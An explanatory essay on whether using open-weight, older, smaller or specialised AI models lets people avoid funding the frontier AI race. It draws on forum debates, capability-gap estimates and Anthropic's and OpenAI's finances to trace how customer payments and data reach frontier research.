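# Using open-weight, older or smaller AI models to avoid funding the frontier race

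## What does it mean to use AI without funding the frontier race?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. These are called frontier models, and the companies that train them are called frontier labs. The frontier race is the competition among developers to build more capable models before their rivals do. Labs sell access by subscription or by the token, a small unit of text used to measure and price usage. Customers can instead use older or smaller models, systems built for one narrow task, or models that anyone can download and run.

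Some people look to these alternatives for a moral reason. They find AI useful, but they believe the frontier race imposes serious risk on others and do not want to support it by paying for or using the companies' products. This conflict does not arise for people who reject the claim about risk, or for people who accept it but have no need of AI and can abstain.

### Where the proposal came from

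In *Using Older AI Models as a Form of Boycott*, posted in July 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, Jacob1 (2025) described relying on ChatGPT as a kind of improved search engine while agreeing with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful models. Jacob1 worried that using the newest models creates demand for the next ones, and wondered whether using only older versions of ChatGPT would avoid this. This raises the questions of whether such a boycott would make sense in principle, for one person or for many together, whether anyone could carry it out, and how much computing power it would take.

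Someone who wants to avoid funding the frontier race might use an older ChatGPT model or download a model and run it at home. The older ChatGPT model runs on OpenAI's computers, so the user needs only a device with a web browser, but they remain OpenAI's customer. Running a downloaded model at home avoids that, but the user has to consider whether their hardware can handle it.

*Using older AI models as a form of boycott* was also posted on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One commenter there liked the plan for another reason: older models use computing power less efficiently, so their users also waste the labs' capacity. The commenter gave no figures. The waste would matter only if the old model took up machines that the lab wanted for something else, and the lab could then retire the model.

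Forum members had argued about paying for ChatGPT since OpenAI first offered a $20 monthly subscription. Those who leaned towards a boycott did not want to fund a company building what they feared. They also thought that refusing to pay would make their warnings more credible, much as being vegan makes animal advocates more credible. Others argued that one subscription makes no difference, that people who worry about AI need to know the tools, and that users who became more productive could donate the gains to safety work.

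The debate intensified in May 2024, when prominent safety researchers left OpenAI and the company dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people. In *Cancelling GPT subscription*, adekcz (2024) argued that OpenAI's conduct had become unacceptable. Meanwhile, one LessWrong user reported paying for no language model because they believed every company selling one was taking part in an unsafe race. Another used only free services and still felt slightly uneasy about contributing. In February 2026, NickLaing (2026) returned to the subject in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, after the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman called for a boycott.

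Most of these people were deciding whether to pay, but Jacob1 wanted to find a substitute. Whether a substitute does what the buyer hopes depends on which one they choose.

### The kinds of model on offer

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that define how it behaves (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). If the developer lets anyone download them, the model is open-weight. The strongest open-weight model is currently Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a reseller's. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max but has not released its weights, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

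Open weights give users less than open source does. Users can run and adapt the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training data and code, which a fully open model also includes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. Such releases are rare. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A buyer looking for "open" AI will therefore nearly always find open weights rather than open source.

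Models also differ in capability. Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of ordinary length, one-eightieth as much. Small models often work under large ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta built its cheap Muse Ember for repetitive work while a bigger model does the planning. Customers who buy a small model may therefore also buy a large one.

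An older model is a former leading model that its developer still offers. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, still qualifies, but TecAdmin lists 11 December 2026 as the date OpenAI will shut it down in its service for software developers. According to Google's schedule, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro will go to a newer model from 1 December. Older models are therefore an awkward answer to Jacob1's question about practice, because the lab decides how long a customer can stay on one, and a boycotter who does nothing may be moved to a new one.

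Specialised systems do one narrow job. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, for example, turns call recordings into text in 40 languages. It needs only one graphics chip, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, so a bank can keep its customers' recordings in-house. General models are increasingly used for specialised work too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using large language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

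Self-hosting means running a model on hardware that the user owns or rents. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B is small enough for many people to run locally, but it is much less capable than Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Qwen 20 points and Claude 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. The gap is smaller for models that run on more powerful hardware. On an earlier version of the index, Mozilla put the best model that fits on one server 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics chip 23 points below. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. People who want to use an open-weight model without hosting it themselves can pay an inference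 provider, a company that runs models for customers and charges by use.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, complicates the choice. Many observers believe that Chinese labs have advanced this way, though several of the labs deny it. Tom's Hardware relays a report that DeepSeek, one of the best known of these labs, is struggling with the closed labs' new defences against distillation. A buyer who picks a distilled model avoids paying the frontier lab, but the model would be worse without that lab's earlier work.

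### How far behind open-weight models are

Switching from closed to open models means giving up some capability. Epoch AI has the most careful general estimate of the gap, published on 29 May 2026 and not yet replaced. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months.

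That result depends partly on how "not significantly better" is defined. Epoch's researchers resampled their test data many times, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the resamples. That is a generous standard. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the estimate rose from four months to six.

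Mozilla's September report reaches nearly the same estimate from different data, with open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It uses measurements by METR, an organisation that rates models by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks they can complete. By Mozilla's figures, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. It also recorded a five-point gap on Epoch's index on 1 September.

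Any measurement of the gap depends on who released a model last. The newest one, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), used a different index and dated each open model from the day its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a buyer who will not use a Chinese model gives up about three months more.

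These figures probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch's researchers cite evidence that these models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones. They add that closed labs do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis that compared separate sets of public and private tests, concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that test results could overstate the gap, since outside companies that host an open model for testing may run it badly.

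The Artificial Analysis index gives a rough measure of the gap between open and closed models. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index so that labs cannot train on most of the test, and the open Kimi K3.1 Pro now trails the closed Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points, 47 to 65. Some of that change reflects real progress by the closed labs and some reflects the new test, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

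The gap also varies by task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, at least six months behind in computer security. Mozilla also found closed models clearly ahead in professional knowledge work, but it found an open model ahead on website coding, and PYMNTS reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Tom's Hardware suggests that export controls and defences against distillation could increase the overall lag to nine months.

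The best open-weight model trails the frontier by three to six months on general tests, a lag that buyers can tolerate in most kinds of work. It can therefore do roughly what frontier models could do in the summer. That may be acceptable to someone who objects to paying frontier labs, but it is less so to someone who objects to the spread of such abilities.

### Four ways a purchase can support the race

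The simplest way customers fund the frontier race is by providing money for research. If they pay a lab more than it costs to run its model for them, the lab can spend the difference on training the next one.

A purchase also helps to persuade investors. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How should one feel morally about using chatbots* tried to reassure users by arguing that paying for ChatGPT adds nothing to AI research, because OpenAI is not short of funds and could sell another billion dollars of stock if it needed to. The commenter thought a $20 subscription probably raises the stock price a little, so existing shareholders give up less of the company when it raises money. But investors buy the stock partly because customers pay, so the buyer still has some influence through the share price. The commenter also granted that a boycott large enough for people to notice, or use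 on a much larger scale, might be different.

A lab can also collect usage data from people who pay nothing. Google, for example, uses data from the free tier of Gemini 4 Hydrogen to improve its products, so the person on LessWrong who paid for nothing and still felt uneasy had reason to. A model running on the user's own machine doesn't have to send any data back.

Wider demand is the hardest to measure. Each new user or firm that builds its work around AI enlarges the market for chips, software and better models later. This can happen even when the model's developer receives very little money. Mozilla estimated in the first edition of its report that open models account for roughly a third of real-world use and 4% of revenue. Switching to an open-weight model can therefore stop the developer from receiving payment and data without reducing demand, and the companies that give weights away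 have commercial reasons to want that demand.

### Two questions and two baselines

Whether switching slows the race is a causal question, and answering it does not settle the moral question of whether switching changes the buyer's part in the race. Many people, for example, refuse meat without thinking that farmers will raise fewer animals because of them.

The forum arguments often mix the two. In the LessWrong discussion *Boycott OpenAI*, one commenter held that an individual boycott hurts the user more than the company, and that donating less than a dollar a month to AI safety organisations would offset a ChatGPT subscription. The commenter admitted to giving no justification for this. Even if the figure is right, the donation would satisfy only someone who cares about net effects, because someone who objects to being a customer of the race would still be one after donating. NickLaing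 also argues from effects, but from those of many people boycotting together, which might be worth some effort if it had even a 5% chance of damaging OpenAI or pushing it to reform.

Both questions need a baseline to compare the switch with. Suppose a subscriber cancels ChatGPT and runs Qwen 3.8-27B at home. Compared with keeping the subscription, OpenAI loses $20 a month, a paying user to show investors, and whatever it could learn from the conversations. Compared with using no AI, OpenAI loses nothing, Alibaba gains a user, a hardware company may gain a sale, and one more person comes to depend on AI. The baseline matters even more for a move from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic receives one-eightieth of the money for the same number of tokens, but that is still more than it would receive if the person used no AI.

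Answering the causal question means comparing the buyer's choice with what they would otherwise have done, which is not always to buy a frontier model. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's September report, 50% of respondents used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Among those who used both, open models may have replaced some use of closed models or added to it, and the survey doesn't show which. The moral question depends less on predicting what the buyer would have done. Even a buyer who would never give up AI could still do so, and anyone who chooses not to can be criticized for taking part in the race.

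## How does a payment to a frontier lab become frontier research?

The best evidence of how a frontier lab spends its customers' money is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Amendments added results for July to September on 2 November and a price range on 10 November. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has put off its own listing, so outsiders still rely on leaks and press reports for its finances.

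### Where $100 goes

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, and it spent $2.38 billion running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that, of every $100 customers paid, $85 was left after this cost, and $66 after also subtracting marketing and the fees Anthropic pays to partners such as the cloud companies that resell Claude.

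Anthropic's largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run models. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the half-year. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most $640 million of this paid for free access to Claude and at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. That is about $36 for every $100 of revenue.

A year earlier the same $100 did something quite different. The table converts the estimates by Tom's Hardware into dollars per $100 of revenue.

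| Per $100 of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving paying customers | $88 | $15 |
| Left after serving | $12 | $85 |
| Left after partner fees and marketing | $2 | $66 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $103 | $36 |

In early 2025, customers' payments barely covered the cost of serving them, and investors paid for nearly all the research. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that, over the whole of 2025, Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue, kept 40% of it after serving costs, and spent $4.1 billion on training. By 2026, customers' payments covered both serving and research compute, with about $30 per $100 left for staff and other costs.

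Those other costs came to slightly more than $30. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year, or about $4 per $100 of revenue. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it came from notes and similar instruments that investors can exchange for shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). These notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though the company spent no cash. Cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). *Anthropic*, a profile by the market-research firm Sacra, puts cash flow from operations at $6.6 billion over the first nine months. Customers were therefore covering the company's day-to-day costs in cash, including research.

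The $36 counted as "research" pays for safety research and employees' everyday use of Claude as well as for building the next frontier model. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Even so, a buyer has little reason to hope that most of the $36 goes to anything other than the race. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

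These figures are all averages over the whole business and do not show the effect of one more sale. Training a model costs the same whether or not one more person subscribes, so a new payment is not split in the proportions shown in the table. The cost of serving the new customer depends on how much they use Claude, and if they buy directly from Anthropic, no reseller takes a fee.

An additional sale may also cost more to serve than the average one. When demand exceeds the capacity Anthropic has booked, it rents compute on short-term contracts at a higher price. It took on an extra $5 billion of this short-term compute in the third quarter, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Based on the figures in Sacra's profile, total compute spending rose from about $48 per $100 of revenue in the second quarter to $58 in the third. If Anthropic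 has to rent this more expensive compute to serve a new customer, it keeps less than $85 of their $100.

The averages describe large businesses better than individuals. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over a year, and Sacra reports that they supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue. The rest came from some 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of about $230 each, close to the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month.

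### How revenue attracts investors' money

Revenue also helps a lab raise money. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, it reported that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion. It planned to spend the new money on safety research, more compute and new products. Run-rate revenue projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). A new $20-a-month subscription therefore immediately adds $240 to run-rate revenue.

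Investors also care about what customers will spend later. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending roughly $900 by September 2026, after accounting for those who left or cut back. An investor who saw that pattern might value a new customer at much more than their first payment.

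Dividing the company's value by its revenue shows how much investors were willing to pay for each dollar of revenue. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and that existing investors expected it to seek a value of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. Four such quarters would bring in $67.2 billion, so at $1.5 trillion the company would be valued at about 22 times its yearly revenue.

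The $22 is Anthropic's total value divided by its total revenue, so it doesn't show that a customer who pays $240 a year makes the company worth over $5,000 more. The company's value depends on much besides current sales, including expected growth, future costs, competition and market sentiment, and it can change a lot while revenue stays the same. In October, investors lowered their estimates from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after Anthropic had disclosed some financial details to them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). The following month Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options and restricted shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that trading opened at $111.50,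 or around $2 trillion. The ratio rose from about 22 to nearly 30 overnight without customers paying any more.

Company value is also different from money a lab can spend. Anthropic gets cash when it sells new shares, but not when existing shareholders sell theirs. It expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the listing. A private sale of shares to business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, raised another $26 billion. Together these come to about $1.55 for each dollar of yearly revenue, far less than the $22 in company value. A high share price still helps the company raise more money when it next sells shares.

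These sums explain why revenue can matter more to a lab than the surplus it leaves, but they do not show how much less Anthropic would have raised with fewer customers. Estimating that would require knowing how investors respond to a change in revenue when everything else stays the same, which a single share sale cannot show.

### Would less revenue mean less research?

Losing a customer will not slow down a lab that already has all the money it can usefully spend on research. Anthropic looks close to that position in the short run. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, before the listing. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts the total it has raised since its founding at $141.1 billion, so most of what investors have put in is still there. At the third quarter's rate of spending, Anthropic's reserves would pay its entire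 compute bill for more than three years with no customers.

Problems other than a lack of money can also delay a training run. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. More subscriptions would not have shortened that delay.

Anthropic also does not have to turn its surplus into faster research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. On most shareholder matters, the company's co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them. But Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's contracts for future compute also suggest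 that it expects to use much more.

#### What happens to the capacity a customer leaves behind

Anthropic says in its prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that customer demand exceeds the compute available and that the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Research and paying customers therefore compete for the same machines. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic had capped customers' usage during peak hours and, according to one source, scheduled training around those hours to save money.

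Suppose a company that uses Claude heavily switches to another supplier. Anthropic could sell the freed capacity to other customers who have been hitting usage limits, and its revenue would hardly change. It could give the capacity to its researchers, which would speed up research, although the company would have less income. Or it could rent less of the expensive short-term compute, losing the customer's payment but also saving a large cost. None of these responses would immediately take compute away from research.

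This argument has limits. Labs also sell their models through cloud companies, which run the models on their own machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may not have enough control over that compute to move it to research. Demand may also exceed supply at busy hours and fall below it at others. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and it cut some prices, which would be odd if it could always replace a lost customer at the old price. A company selling shares also has a reason to describe its product as oversubscribed. The short-term compute is better evidence of excess demand than that description, because Anthropic paid extra for it.

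#### Contracts that outlast a fall in demand

Losing customers would not quickly reduce the compute Anthropic has to pay for. An earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus described at least $518 billion of planned spending over a decade with six partners. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by KSL, found that about 80% of this was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use. For instance, if Anthropic uses less of Google's compute than it promised to buy, it must pay Google the difference. A lab that must pay for chips its customers aren't using might well give them to its researchers.

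The same contracts make revenue more important over several years. By 10 November the total commitments had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The $70.7 billion is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Customers have promised Anthropic much less. Sacra puts its contracted but not yet recorded revenue at $13.8 billion.

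Anthropic's savings would not cover the gap for long. The Standard reports that about $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due before the end of 2030. The cash and investments from September and the money from the listing come to around $237 billion, a little over half of that. Anthropic will need customers or further investors to cover the rest, and a lasting loss of customers would make investors harder to find.

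Anthropic could also cut back before then, because some deals are easier to leave. At full delivery, it will pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware, either side can end that deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods finish in January and March 2027. If revenue fell and stayed low, Anthropic could end the deal and give up that compute, including some it might have used for research.

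#### Revenue forecasts and future compute

Revenue most clearly influences the compute that Anthropic has not bought yet. The company links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must guess future demand. If it buys too little, it has to turn customers away. Fortune (2026) reported that in February Amodei said he was spending less aggressively than he might because buying too much could ruin the company, even if the miscalculation was slight. Axios adds that he has signalled he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much.

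Anthropic's researchers also use the computing capacity that the company buys to meet expected demand. When Anthropic (2026) announced a large compute deal with Google and Broadcom, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the new capacity would serve a growing customer base and let Claude "define the frontier of AI development". So a payment made today adds to the sales on which the next demand forecast is based, the forecast supports a larger order for chips, and some of those chips train models a year or more later.

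One cancelled subscription is too small to affect any of these decisions. Even if a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, Anthropic would lose $240 million a year, about a third of one percent of its revenue at the third quarter's pace. Losing one of its five biggest customers, however, would be enough to change a forecast. Together they accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average.

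A large and lasting fall in revenue would therefore probably slow Anthropic's research, but only after a delay. A small fall, or one that investors expect to be temporary, might make no difference, or might even free up compute for research in the meantime.

### OpenAI's customers and its investors

OpenAI depends more on investors, because its customers have not covered its costs. Its revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion and its costs were well above that, according to leaked accounts reported in the Russian-language article *Выручка OpenAI оказалась на $20 млрд ниже прежних оценок* (2026). The company raised $122 billion in a funding round in March 2026. A subscriber's payment reduces how much OpenAI must raise and gives investors a reason to invest, but it does not finance research on its own.

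The effect of losing a customer is hard to predict because it depends on how investors respond. If they would readily replace the lost revenue, as the LessWrong commenter who pointed to OpenAI's stock believed, research continues and shareholders give up slightly more of the company. If investors are already worried about losses, the missing revenue could make them less willing to invest. A boycott would then have more effect on OpenAI than on a lab with years of cash in reserve.

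Investors watch revenue closely, even when they disagree about how to count it. In late September, media reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. The Financial Times reported on 8 October that OpenAI had told investors the figure was approaching $50 billion. Reuters could not independently verify this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*. The higher figure came from OpenAI's investors trying to compare the company directly with Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, counts sales made through cloud partners.

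Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports an anonymous source's explanation that the earlier, higher figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. The $20 billion gap therefore does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's sales fell. The $1.4 trillion valuation then under discussion was 20 times OpenAI's yearly revenue on the higher figure and 28 times on the lower one. Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic can be misleading for the same reason, because part of Anthropic's revenue goes to partners as fees.

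### Does free or loss-making use drain a lab?

If paying a lab helps it, costing it money might seem to hurt it. The LessWrong commenter who hoped that users of older models would waste the labs' computing power made this kind of argument. It also applies to people who use a chatbot without paying, and to subscribers whose use costs the lab more than they pay.

Free access used at most $640 million of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, or about 7% of the total. When compute is scarce, some of those machines could otherwise serve paying customers or train models. But Anthropic decides how much free access to offer and can reduce it if the cost becomes a problem. The $640 million is better understood as advertising, since some people who try Claude for free later pay for it.

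Free users can also bring in money. Sacra reports that OpenAI has tested advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a cheap plan, and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August. People who never pay add to that number, which OpenAI can present to investors and advertisers.

A lab can lose money overall while gaining from almost every customer, because its total loss includes the cost of training new models. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026 even though its revenue was nearly seven times its serving cost. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* cites press reports of a quarterly loss of $11.5 billion or more at OpenAI and an allegation that it spends about $5 to deliver each dollar of product. The idea that paying customers lose a lab money usually starts from such losses, but a company-wide loss cannot establish it.

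Individual subscribers can still cost more than they pay, because the fee is fixed and their usage is not. If serving costs Anthropic about $14.60 per $100 of sales on average, a person on the $20 plan would need to use roughly $137 worth of Claude in a month, at average prices, before Anthropic lost money on serving them. Usage limits may stop them first. Even a subscriber who used that much would add $240 to Anthropic's run-rate revenue and look to investors like any other subscriber.

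Deliberately wasting a lab's compute is therefore a poor substitute for leaving. It costs the lab little, the lab can limit that cost, and the waster still counts as a user. Waste would hurt the lab most when compute is scarce, but some of the harm would then fall on other customers waiting for the same machines.

### What labs learn from their users

A lab can use conversations to learn what people want from a model and where it fails, and can train later models on them. Free users, such as those whose data Google collects through Gemini, can therefore contribute to research in a way that does not appear in revenue.

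Many users can limit this contribution by keeping their data out of training. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users opt out of training on their conversations since April 2023. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its free and individual paid plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Both companies' standard business terms have excluded customers' data from training unless the customer agrees to share it. Companies can change these terms and settings, so anyone who wants to withhold data needs to check the current ones.

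If a person opts out of training, the lab can still include their use when it counts how often people use each model and when demand peaks, which helps it plan how much compute to buy. It can also report them as an active user.

Money and training data tend to come from different customers. Fees based on usage made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up 21%. Much of the usage revenue comes from developers and businesses whose terms keep their data out of training by default. Someone who moves from a paid plan to a free one stops paying but may still supply conversations for training. If they also opt out of training, the lab mainly gains a larger user count, perhaps someone to show advertisements to, and a chance that they will pay again.

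## Does an older, smaller or specialised model withhold that money?

A customer who swaps one OpenAI model for another still pays OpenAI, but the bill can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on how the customer pays and which model they choose. Specialised systems come from a much wider range of sellers, but some of those sellers pass part of each payment to a frontier lab.

### Older models

A lab has already paid to train its older models, so revenue from them only has to cover the cost of running them, and the lab can spend the rest on its next model. Anthropic's prospectus describes a strategy of reinvesting revenue in research, staff and computing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Anthropic can reinvest revenue from older Claude models in the same way.

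Jacob1's plan does not change what a subscriber pays. A $20 ChatGPT subscription costs $20 whichever available model they use, and if that model is cheaper to run, OpenAI keeps slightly more of the money.

Customers who pay by the token may pay more for an older model. In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, while November's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. The difference was larger in Anthropic's October *Pricing*, which listed Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75 and the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. An older model may also cost more to run, so the higher price does not necessarily leave the lab with a larger surplus.

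### The reward for releasing a new model

The better argument for staying on an older model is that if new models bring in most of the money, customers who decline them make new releases less rewarding. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to an AFP report published by TechCentral.ie. The company also said each new version of Claude had boosted sales.

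How much money a customer withholds by staying on an older model depends on what it would otherwise have spent. Suppose a firm pays a lab $1,000 a month for an older model and would pay $1,500 for the lab's new one. By staying on the older model, it withholds $500 a month. If it would pay $1,000 for either model, it withholds nothing. In both cases the lab still receives $1,000 a month, which can fund research.

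A firm that will not leave for a rival's newer model can also give the lab less reason to hurry, because labs release new models partly to stop customers switching to a better one. This works only if the lab knows the firm will stay, and the lab sees only that someone is using an old model. That person might be a boycotter or a programmer who has not yet updated some software.

The 80% figure covers all of Anthropic's recent models, including cheap ones, so it doesn't measure the share that came from frontier models. If someone switches to a newly released small model, their spending still counts towards the 80%.

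Rapid growth could produce a high figure even if few customers replaced an old model with a new one. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third. If first-quarter customers had kept spending the same amount on the same models, and all the growth had come from newer ones, the newer models would have brought in (16.8 − 4.7) / 16.8, or 72%, of third-quarter revenue. The comparison with the 80% is rough because the AFP report does not name the quarter. Growth on that scale may depend on new models, but the 80% does not measure how much revenue Anthropic would have lost without them.

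### How long an older model stays available

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months later. It also removed the model from ChatGPT Work and from Codex, its coding product, for people who sign in with a subscription. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that OpenAI directed users to newer models, including GPT-6 Astra for Codex. Anyone who had chosen GPT-5.5 in these products to avoid supporting its successors therefore had to use one of them or stop using the products.

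Software developers can still use GPT-5.5 through the API, which lets their programs send requests to OpenAI's models. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent record of release and shutdown dates, listed it as active on 26 November. The table compares the record's dates with the dates on which OpenAI removed the same models from ChatGPT for most users, with the time since release in brackets.

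| Model | Released | Left ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 February 2026 (21 months) | 14 January 2027 (32 months) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 (6 months) | 11 December 2026 (16 months) |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 (4 months) | 1 April 2027 (17 months) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 (nearly 6 months) | No date announced |

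OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model from the API, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. Under that policy, GPT-5.5 should remain available until at least late May 2027. OpenAI has not always kept this promise. On 14 October it gave notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, only three months later. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying OpenAI for dedicated capacity.

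OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back because some paying subscribers complained, as the company acknowledged in January when it announced the model's final retirement (OpenAI, 2026). By then only 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026). Complaints can delay a model's retirement, but a group that small is unlikely to keep it running indefinitely.

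A person who always switches to the oldest model still on offer would pay for every generation a few months late. That weakens the lab's incentive to release a model early, but the lab can still count on their money.

### One lab, several prices

Frontier labs sell small models alongside their large ones because customers differ in what they need and how much they will pay. A law firm might pay a high price for the best analysis of a difficult contract, while a shop sorting thousands of customer emails needs something much cheaper. By selling models at different prices, a lab can keep the shop as a customer without lowering the price the law firm pays for its best model.

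A buyer who chooses a smaller model may be following the lab's advice. Anthropic recommends its Haiku models for simple tasks, Sonnet for most production work and Opus for the most complex reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above all three, but Anthropic advises customers in the document *Claude Fable 5.2* to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

Labs also price each tier of model separately. When OpenAI faced pressure from cheaper rivals in July, it cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by about 80% and its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%, but left the price of its top model, Sol, unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). It could therefore compete for routine work without charging less for the hardest work.

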